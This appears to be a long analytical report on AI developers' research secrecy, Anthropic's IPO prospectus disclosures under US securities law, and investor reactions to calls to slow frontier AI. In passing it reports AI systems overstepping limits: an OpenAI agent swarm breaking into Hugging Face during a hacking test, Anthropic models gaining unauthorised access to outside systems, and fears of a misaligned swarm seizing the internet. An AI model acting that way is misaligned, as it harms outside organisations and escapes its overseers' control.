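Google DeepMind had a more openly commercial reason for its restrictions. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

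DeepMind's new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. After a delay that long, a paper on a flaw in Google's best model might come out when customers had already moved to its successor. Two people said that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as saying that a current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, the earlier Google research that most chatbots depend on.

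Researchers said that Google had held back work in which its own models performed worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. That would be ordinary selective disclosure. But they said it had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as self-interest because a rival's faults would normally help Google's sales. Perhaps managers wanted to avoid a public fight over each other's faults.

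None of the reported papers was about the race, though competition seems to have been the reason for the secrecy. Secrecy could slow the race a little by keeping useful methods from rivals, which is the reason Anthropic gave in 2023 for not publishing research on making models more capable. An embargo on a new training method is therefore easier to defend than one on a test in which Gemini, Google's own model, does badly.

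Investors are more closely linked to the decision in this case than in the others. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, the Financial Times noted that DeepMind had become central to Google's efforts to make money from AI while investors worried that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI. That gives managers a motive to restrict research, but it doesn't show that any shareholder asked for an embargo. Google has a large and profitable advertising business, so it depends much less on outside funding than OpenAI or Anthropic. If it restricted research anyway, competition for customers may be enough to make a developer secretive even when it doesn't need to raise money.

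Researchers at the research firm Zeki think that the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki's figures in Fortune (2026). The timing of the departures is consistent with Zeki's view, but other explanations also fit, such as the soaring value of Anthropic's shares. DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the figures.

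### Staff who spoke out

Some evidence suggests that inconvenient research was not withheld or softened. In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its IPO, employees spoke publicly about AI killing everyone. Evan Hubinger, who led the company's alignment science at the time, put the chance above 10% within a decade. When Jacob Coxon resigned, he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly.

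If Anthropic had been silencing staff to protect the share sale, it would have had an obvious reason to suppress Hubinger's estimate. A fund manager might skip a technical paper on release dates but would surely notice a senior scientist at the company putting humanity's chance of survival below nine in ten. Hubinger's case is stronger evidence of openness than Coxon's because Hubinger expected to keep working there.

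More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Many of them presumably owned shares in their employers. That many signatures is hard to reconcile with the idea that shares keep nearly everyone quiet, although signing a letter with 1,100 others carries less personal risk than publishing a paper alone. OpenAI's old non-disparagement terms, which applied to departing employees, threatened an individual's money much more directly.

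However, a company could tolerate a great deal of alarming talk and still refuse employees permission to publish research based on internal records. Hubinger needed no records from Anthropic to give his opinion, and his estimate concerned AI in general. Coxon criticised the companies' conduct, but he had already decided to leave. An employee who wanted to estimate how much an Anthropic launch had hurried its rivals would need internal plans and testing records, and probably permission to publish them.

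All this makes a general ban on alarming views very unlikely, at least at Anthropic, but companies may still treat research more strictly than opinions. The four cases can't show how often research is withheld or softened, because they became public only when somebody left, complained or leaked. If one such dispute in ten becomes public, four cases would imply about forty in total, but there may be few others if nearly all of them do.

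The grades in the table are based on the public evidence. A "yes" in the last column would need a document or a first-hand account connecting the decision to funding, sales or the share price.

| Case | Did the company hold research back? | Does the evidence show that money was the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's economic research, 2025 | Probably. WIRED's unnamed sources and Cunningham's message point that way, but OpenAI denies it and no blocked paper is public. | No. Landymore infers a financial motive, and political caution fits at least as well. |
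| Miles Brundage at OpenAI, 2024 | To some extent. He described the limits first-hand, but named no blocked paper and thought some limits reasonable. | No. He mentioned the industry's financial conflicts only in general terms. |
| *Decoding Intentions*, 2023 | No. Georgetown had already published it when Altman complained. | No. Altman cited the FTC's investigation. |
| Google DeepMind's publication rules, 2025 | Very probably. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting, and the rules included a six-month embargo. | Partly. The reports point to commercial competition, but nothing shows that investors asked for the rules. |

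## What does a share offering oblige a developer to say about its pace?

A private company can keep most of its research to itself, but once it sells shares to the public, it has to tell buyers about anything important that could harm their investment, and they can sue if it leaves something out. A frontier developer that goes public in the US must explain how its pace could hurt its shareholders. It doesn't have to study how its pace affects rivals or the public, unless the answer would matter to shareholders.

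### The rules for a prospectus

In an S-1, a company describes its business, accounts, management and plans for the money. Item 105 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) disclosure rules also requires it to set out its risk factors, meaning the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky". The company must explain how each risk affects it, and the SEC discourages warnings that could apply to any company. Companies still include many of these, usually under a heading for general risks.

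A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. To decide whether an uncertain event is material, US courts weigh its probability against its size. Suppose a developer worth $1.1 trillion has a study of its own effect on the race, and there is a 5% chance that regulators respond to the study by imposing a delay that costs shareholders $100 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, or about 0.5% of the company's value, and a judge could plausibly rule the study material or immaterial. If the study were unlikely to affect the company's finances, the company wouldn't have to disclose it, even if the public wanted to read it.

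Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of material fact, or omitted a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has few defences, mainly that the buyer already knew the truth or that the shares fell for another reason. Directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they prove that they investigated properly.

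The State of AI, a small news site, argues that Anthropic's S-1 changed what it meant for the company to talk about extinction, because its officers and directors had to sign the filing. For the previous five years, such talk had carried little risk and had helped Anthropic stand out from its rivals.

The rules also limit publicity. A company generally can't offer shares before it files, and courts and the SEC can treat publicity that stirs interest in the shares as an offer. If a company breaks the rules, the SEC may delay the sale, and buyers may be able to return their shares for a refund. In 2004, Google added a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its prospectus because the magazine had published it during the offering. When Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026, it announced the filing in two short paragraphs, under a rule that permits little beyond the basic details.

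These limits don't ban research. Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September, between the confidential filing and the public one, and Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace the same month. A nervous lawyer might still have objected to a paper on racing that autumn, but the publicity rules can't explain why Anthropic hadn't published one in earlier years.

Forecasts are legally riskier in an IPO than after it. Since 1995, a safe harbour has protected listed companies' forward-looking statements if they come with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded IPOs from it. Companies going public therefore tend to leave forecasts out, which helps explain why the estimates of Anthropic's 2028 revenue came from banks. Courts may still dismiss a suit over a forecast if the prospectus warned specifically enough of what could go wrong. A developer that wrote "our next model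 will make rivals hurry" in its prospectus would be making a forecast without the safe harbour's protection. If it wrote "our last model made rivals hurry", it would be stating a fact and would need evidence for it.

### When a finding becomes a liability

A company can protect itself most easily with a broad warning. A statement such as "AI development could outpace our safeguards" will hold up in court whether or not there is an accident. But a warning that something could happen may mislead investors if it has already happened.

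In 2018, Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. According to shareholders who later sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, an internal memo warned executives that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the shareholders had a plausible case, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle it.

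A finding about the race could cause the same trouble. Suppose a developer warns in its prospectus that "competition could lead companies to shorten safety testing". If nobody at the company has looked into it, the sentence is fine. But if a researcher there has already shown that the company's spring launch led a rival to halve its testing, and the finding is material, the warning starts to look like a half-truth because it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. The company would then have to disclose the result or risk a lawsuit, a choice it would have avoided by never running the study.

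Ignorance doesn't fully protect a developer, though. A company that describes its safety testing as thorough is liable if the testing was poor, even if nobody checked. Directors and banks also have their own reason to ask awkward questions, since their defence depends on having investigated. Their lawyers would probably ask a frontier developer for its internal assessments of major risks, which might well include a study of the race.

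There is a good argument that hiding a material risk exposes a company to more legal risk than disclosing it. A buyer who was warned about a risk will struggle to claim that the company concealed it. John Coffee, who teaches securities law at Columbia University, thinks Anthropic's warnings limit its liability in this way. An unpublished study could also hurt the company more in court than an unpublished suspicion. In a fraud case, unlike one under Section 11, shareholders must show that the company knew the truth or was reckless about it, and a finished report in its files would be excellent evidence of that.

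The potential damages suggest that Section 11 alone gives Anthropic only a modest reason to disclose a finding about the race. Damages are measured from the price a buyer paid, capped at the offering price of $83. If the shares were worth $63 when investors sued, the most they could recover on all 980 million shares would be $19.6 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could attribute to other causes. But the shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). They would have to fall about 15% from that price before Section 11 damages began, so the earlier invented example, in which a leaked study cut the valuation by 3%, would produce no damages.

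The same arithmetic weakens the claim that liability deters a developer from running the study. Lawyers may still advise against it, because their job is to guard against even unlikely lawsuits and they would get no credit for a useful paper on racing. There is a hint of this worry in Anthropic's own risk factors, where the company warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

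### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its public S-1 to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the section's 69,800 words with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Less commonly, Anthropic's list warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and noted that people "within our organization" shared the concern, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

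That warning is at level 1 on the levels of admission. It is a remarkable thing to tell people while asking for their money, but it is about AI in general.

In the September draft, which Reuters saw before the filing became public, Anthropic wrote that developing its models and expanding their uses "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm" (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026)). This is a level 1 statement about one company's products. It sounds much more like a confession because it concerns Anthropic's own conduct, but it doesn't belong at level 4, since Anthropic measured nothing and didn't mention the race, and the sentence would be just as true if OpenAI had published it.

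According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also warned that the wider industry might not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach could not fully reduce. This warning is close to level 2, and it attributes the danger to other developers.

The statements about pace are mostly at level 3. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. According to Mills, the company admitted that this could conflict with safety, because capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safeguards. Boston 25 News quotes a further warning that, because Anthropic's models now contribute to its research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Taken alone, this second warning is closer to level 1, because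 Anthropic attributes the risk to automation rather than competition.

Anthropic also warned of the opposite problem. Its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt similar ones, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This is level 3, since Anthropic can only lose ground in a race it has joined. Together, the two warnings protect Anthropic in court both if it moves too fast and there is an accident and if it is careful and loses customers to OpenAI. Both risks are real, so Anthropic was right to disclose them, but an investor who reads both warnings still doesn't know which risk the company expects to take.

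The business sections give a better idea. In the draft, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of model releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Yeni Safak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. That figure probably overstates how much sales depend on speed, because customers who would have been content with last year's model tend to switch when a new one arrives. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If he is right, Anthropic told shareholders in October much the same thing OpenAI's chief scientist had written about OpenAI in September.

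The statement nearest to level 4 is in the founders' letter at the front. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, quotes the founders on holding back their most capable model until it had adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". The founders name a specific decision and claim that it changed Anthropic's position in the race, but they don't say how much revenue or ground Anthropic lost, or whether any rival sped up or slowed down in response.

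Lawyers working on a prospectus normally ask for support for factual claims like this one, so Anthropic may have some internal evidence of what the delay cost it, such as records of lost orders or of customers who chose another model. Similar records could help begin to answer the harder question of what its launches cost other developers.

As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic keeps to the position it has held in public since June, that it won't slow down alone. It at least told investors and the public the same thing. A promise to slow down alone would have worried shareholders, and it would have been a forward-looking statement with no safe harbour. The S-1 doesn't prevent Anthropic from changing its mind, because under Section 11 courts judge a registration statement by the facts at the time it took effect.

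### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Reporters called Anthropic's risk factors the most extreme in IPO history, but Mowshowitz thought the company had played the danger down "quite a lot". In his reading, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated controlling AI as a mostly routine problem, and tried to sound like a normal company.

The two views differ mainly in what they compare the S-1 with. It is extraordinary compared with other prospectuses, but quite mild compared with what Anthropic's own people say in public. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, and Hubinger's estimate is also in double figures. A reader who knew only that AI "could" pose existential risks might assume the company thought the chance was far lower.

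A lawyer could reasonably advise leaving the percentages out, because they are personal guesses and the company would have to defend any it printed. Liability also gives a company little reason to be candid about the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. It gives the company more reason to be precise about a smaller accident, such as a model shutting down a hospital network, because many people could sue afterwards.

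Mowshowitz's other complaint is that Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. The evidence is mixed. The founders boast of forgone revenue in their letter, and the company warned in the draft that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, as The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange a few days before the S-1 became public, in which Amodei defended the company's record to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei's examples of costly choices included delaying the Mythos model, the dispute with the Department of War over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin had listed Anthropic's huge computing deals and its decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow or stop.

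Only some of Amodei's examples concern pace. Refusing a Chinese customer costs Anthropic money but doesn't necessarily slow its research, and the military dispute was about what the models could be used for. Anthropic most clearly gave up speed when it delayed Mythos. Calvin's list bears more directly on whether it would do that again.

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects to how Anthropic framed the risks. The S-1 lists job losses, rogue agents and the concentration of power, but as possible harms to Anthropic. He and Oxfam keep a register of 103 AI risks that records who has already been harmed by them. It includes harms that he says the prospectus left out, such as the erosion of a Polish doctor's skills through overreliance on an algorithm. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone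 else.

His description is fair, though the cause is mostly Item 105, which covers risks to the investment. The same limit would apply to a finding that an Anthropic launch had made rivals cut their testing. The harm would fall mainly on the public, so Anthropic would have to mention it only if it expected some of that harm to affect the company through regulation, lawsuits or lost customers.

The reports that Delaware law requires of public benefit corporations may be a better place for such a finding. As one of these corporations, Anthropic must periodically report on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects, who arguably include anyone a more dangerous race would harm. Chakravorti writes that its disclosures under that duty have so far described its efforts but not their results.

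Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more impressed. He credits Anthropic with making its own safety rules and explaining its decisions, but thinks it is weak at reporting its own failures. In the corporate scandals he cites, from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the problem well before outsiders did. Anthropic did report some failures in the S-1, including, as Mills notes, that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had already made such breaches public, so a purely hypothetical warning would have been misleading. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it has any findings about the race that it would have had to disclose in the same way.

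### The comparison with SpaceX

SpaceX filed its prospectus in June 2026, after absorbing xAI. Risk factors take up about 38 of its 277 pages, or 14%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's S-1. SpaceX also has to warn investors about rockets and satellites, so its AI risks must take up even less space.

A page count is a poor measure of candour because a company can repeat itself at length, as Mowshowitz complains Anthropic did. The difference in tone between Anthropic and SpaceX is more telling. Gadinis quotes SpaceX describing the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of xAI's chatbot Grok as "intended to provide users with greater flexibility and control". He attributes the difference to how each company makes money. xAI relies heavily on advertising, so it benefits when people spend longer with a less restrained chatbot, while Anthropic sells to banks, insurers and drugmakers that want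 predictability.

On this account, warning about danger suits Anthropic's business, and keeping warnings short suits SpaceX's. The passage about Grok is a product description and doesn't even reach level 1, but it would be unfair to grade SpaceX's whole prospectus on it. Both companies were subject to the same securities law, which left them a lot of freedom in how they described AI.

### What the filing leaves out

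In the September draft, Anthropic gave no figure for its spending on safety. It called the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, and wrote that safety had to compete with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development, but not how much of that went to safety.

Other published figures allow a rough guess at the computing part. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, and perhaps $6 billion of that went on research, training and internal use. If the 6% safety share from its sample week in July held for the whole period, safety work used about $360 million of computing power in six months. The true figure could easily be half or double that, and the estimate excludes salaries, which may be the larger cost. Anthropic has the records to calculate the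 actual figure.

The reported passages also contain no estimate of how Anthropic's launches affect other developers. As with the safety figure, the rules give no clear reason to expect one.

An IPO makes it easier to see whether a company has softened its warnings. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its S-1 and every earlier confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. When reporters first wrote about Anthropic's September draft, Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, an investor in the company, said people were "just reacting to a draft". Anyone can now compare the drafts with the final text.

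The warning became stronger in at least one place. Reuters quoted a sentence from the September draft about AI concentrating power and wealth in ways that could harm society. In the October version that Nolan quotes, Anthropic added that this could happen "both within and between countries" and could "erode trust". One sentence about inequality is little evidence of how the company handled its statements on pace, but a researcher could compare those across the drafts in an afternoon. OpenAI will have to publish its drafts too if it goes ahead with its own offering.

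## How did investors react when developers called for a slower pace?

If speaking openly about pace costs AI developers money, the events of autumn 2026 should have shown it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down while the company was preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI's chief executive agreed. AI shares fell around the world on the next trading day, though most of the companies that lost value had said nothing about slowing down. Less than ten weeks later, investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares.

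### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

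He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals.
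3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking on its own. Evaluators can check whether a developer keeps a promise to slow down, but they don't slow it much themselves. They also cost little by Anthropic's standards. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That averages $200 million a year, about 0.25% of the $81 billion a year that Anthropic was earning at its October pace.

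Amodei conceded that AI was starting to improve itself at Anthropic too, and that the company had seen similar but less severe incidents. He also wrote that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". This puts the essay at level 3. He didn't estimate how much Anthropic's launches had hurried anyone else, and he described the company as having tried to put "prudence over profit". His claim that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" could also reassure investors.

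Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety concerns and calling it an "ill-advised moment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. He may well have been sincere, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait because it had fallen behind Anthropic in valuation that spring. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing.

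### Trading on 14 September

Investors could first respond on Monday 14 September. *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives intraday prices. The Los Angeles Times' figures appear to be closing prices.

| Company | Fall during trading | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | As much as 13.2% | 11% |
| AMD | 5.6% | 4% |
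| Nvidia | 3.5% | 3%, to $210.96 |

During trading, the Philadelphia chip index, which tracks semiconductor companies, was down 6%, and the Nasdaq 100, which tracks large, mostly technology companies, was down 1.7%. The chip index may have recovered a little by the close, since Nvidia and AMD did.

Any wider recovery didn't last. Major US indexes hit seven-month lows on 19 November (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so they were lower than after the September sell-off. But there had been two months of other news since then. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, attributes the weakness in AI shares to worries about spending, weaker demand and investors' impatience for returns.

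### Separating the essay from the other news

Economists could use an event study to estimate how much of Monday's fall the essay caused. They would look at ordinary days to see how a share moves with the market, then calculate:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move, and b is how strongly the share responds when the market does. Suppose a is zero and Nvidia usually moves 1.5% when the Nasdaq 100 moves 1%. With the index down 1.7%, Nvidia would be expected to fall about 2.6%. It fell 3.5%, so its abnormal return was about −1%.

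That estimate is probably too small. The Nasdaq 100 fell partly because of the essay, so subtracting its fall removes some of the effect the study is meant to measure. Using a foreign index wouldn't solve the problem, because European technology shares fell 2.3% the same day.

The method also works badly when several things happen at once. Altman's news about the listing reached investors at about the same time as the essay. Government bond yields, which influence other borrowing costs, were at their highest in years. If traders also expected central banks to raise interest rates, shares in fast-growing companies would have been especially vulnerable, because much of their value lies in distant profits. A profit due in ten years is worth about 9% less today if investors discount it at 11% a year instead of 10%.

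Some of the alarm also came before the essay. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the previous week, and on 10 September Anthropic had published a report on people misusing its models. A careful study would include any losses from the week before. If AI shares were already falling, Monday's drop might have partly continued that decline, or the warnings might have had a larger effect than that day's drop alone.

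SoftBank's fall shows why the listing news matters. SoftBank owns a large stake in OpenAI, and a delayed IPO means a longer wait before it can easily sell any of that stake. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which fell 3% to 6%, had no comparable interest in when OpenAI listed. If the essay alone would have lowered SoftBank's shares about as much as theirs, the postponed IPO is an obvious explanation for the other 5 to 8 percentage points of SoftBank's fall. However, SoftBank's shares may also react more strongly than chipmakers' shares to any bad news about AI.

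Even a clean estimate of the essay's effect would have two very different interpretations. Roughly, the fall in a share price equals

(rise in the chance of a slowdown) × (share of the company's value that a slowdown would destroy)

Nvidia's 3% fall could mean that investors thought a slowdown had become 10 percentage points more likely and would destroy 30% of the company's value. It could also mean that they thought a slowdown had become 5 points more likely and would destroy 60% of its value.

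Several analysts thought a real slowdown was unlikely. Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while rivals pushed ahead, and Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley still forecast more than $1.2 trillion of AI spending by 2027. In a passage about developers' growth, the Los Angeles Times quoted Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis as saying there was "not going to be a material slowdown". If most investors agreed with them, the modest fall in Nvidia's shares is weak evidence of how expensive an actual slowdown would be.

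### Who lost money

Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares in September, so they had no public share price that could fall when their chief executives spoke. SpaceX is the closest to an exception, since it had listed in June and Musk had backed Amodei. Its shares were down 2.5% during trading.

Shares in companies that sell equipment for the AI build-out fell more than shares in companies that buy it. Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make machines for chip factories, fell 8% and 7%. Bloom Energy, which sells power equipment, fell 8.9%. Meta and Amazon, two of the biggest buyers of chips, fell just over 1.4%. This suggests that investors were worried mainly about lower spending on chips and data centres, which would hurt sellers more than buyers, who would keep the cash they didn't spend.

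Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, asked who would pay for the infrastructure if the race slowed, since the leases, debt and power contracts would remain. Anthropic has signed many such contracts, so if a slowdown reduced its sales, it could not count on its suppliers to bear the cost.

Anthropic's suppliers still funded it, even though Nvidia and AMD had both lost value after Amodei's essay. On the day of the sell-off, Reuters reported that Nvidia was in talks to become an anchor investor in the IPO, meaning one that commits to a large purchase in advance. In November, Nvidia, Google, AMD and other big companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

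Investors may have thought that pacing would help Anthropic. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown big enough to encourage regulation and control its form, which could keep competitors out. The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more sympathetic to slowing down, but notes that the call came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

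The investor Michael Burry, who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery" and as cover for slowing growth. Anthropic's growth did slow that quarter, which partly supports his claim. But revenue was still rising quickly, and a company trying to hide a slowdown would be unlikely to report the figures to shareholders a few weeks later.

If investors thought the call was hype, or that it would protect the leading developers, they had no reason to value Anthropic less because of it. Even investors who took it at face value could assume that OpenAI would slow down too, leaving the two companies in roughly the same positions.

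A finding against one company would not assure investors that its competitors would slow down too, because regulators might restrict that company alone. We can't infer from September's prices how investors would respond to such a finding, because Amodei called for everyone to slow down and did not report a finding against any one company.

### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

Investors' expectations for Anthropic remained high at first after the essay. Later in September, The New Indian Express still reported that people expected the listing to value the company at more than $2 trillion. The big reduction, to $1.5 trillion, came in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its growth had slowed.

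The table shows what happened next. The values include stock options and restricted shares, and most are based on the $1.5 trillion valuation at the IPO price.

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Approximate value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early November, expected range | $70 to $78 | $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion |
| 18 November, IPO price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
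| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
| Three trading days after the debut | About $78 | $1.4 trillion |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | $1.7 trillion |
| 30 November, last reported trade | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion |
| 3 December, midday | $121.04 | $2.2 trillion |

Investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Some investors probably asked for more than they wanted because they expected to receive only part of their order. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, received about half of the roughly $10 billion it requested.

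The banks later used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the offering to more than $93 billion, as finanzen.at's *Prediction* (2026) reports. Including the private sale, investors put nearly $120 billion into Anthropic's shares that autumn, knowing that its chief executive wanted the industry to slow down.

Still, $1.5 trillion was a quarter less than the $2 trillion that investors had discussed, and reporters gave several reasons for caution.

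Slowing growth best fits the timing of the drop in valuations, because the growth figures were new and Amodei's essay had already been public for weeks. Investors were also worried that cheaper open models would take some of Anthropic's customers. Both concerns are relevant to the forecasts that justified Anthropic's price. The essay may still have had a smaller effect, since we don't know what the company would have been worth without it.

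The sell-off in technology shares mattered too, especially after the listing. On Anthropic's first day, the Nasdaq composite fell 2.3%, and the S&P 500 fell for the sixth session in a row. Jensen Huang's sudden resignation as head of Nvidia had unsettled investors that month. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Now Trading as ANT* (2026) put the shares at about $78 three trading days after the debut, below what buyers in the IPO had paid. Shares in very large offerings often fall early on. Each of the dozen largest US listings since 2008 dropped below its opening price at some point in its first year, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic closes first day at $97.17 after record $1.5 trillion IPO*, which republishes news reports.

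Political backlash is the hardest reason to separate from the slowdown call. HeadTopics mentions a possible crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027 and growing public hostility to AI. Protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the debut. Amodei's warnings may have added to the public's fear of AI, and he had asked for regulation. A shareholder who sold because she expected strict new laws might have been reacting partly to his essay, even if she never cited it.

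Brad Gerstner, a technology investor, says, "The market knows how to price risk." Anthropic's IPO is some evidence for this view. Buyers had the prospectus's warnings about existential risk, as well as Amodei's call to slow down, and they paid more than the top of the expected range. But investors can only price what they know about or suspect. A general warning that developers have repeated for years should move the shares very little. An unpublished finding about a company's effect on its rivals can affect the price only if investors suspect it.

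### When Anthropic slowed down alone

A closer test of investors' reaction came on 30 November, eleven days after the listing, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model.

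Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" that the company's caution had already caused.

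This went further than the position Mowshowitz had found in Anthropic's S-1 a month earlier, which was that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, from $91.88 to $106.45, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated price report. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value.

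Investors did not necessarily welcome the delay. MarketBeat lists it as bad news for the shares, alongside two pieces of good news. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its main global indexes, which would require many funds to buy the shares, and an analyst had estimated that annualised revenue could approach $89 billion by December. The shares were also recovering from their slide the week before.

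The delay's direct cost could easily have been too small to detect. If Anthropic received all its future revenue six weeks late, and investors discounted it at 10% a year, the company would be worth about 1.1% less. On the $1.2 trillion that its outstanding shares were worth before the announcement, that is about $13 billion. An analyst couldn't isolate a 1.1% loss within a 15.9% gain when so much else was happening. The rise makes it unlikely that investors saw the delay as a disaster, such as a sign that Anthropic was about to lose its lead for good.

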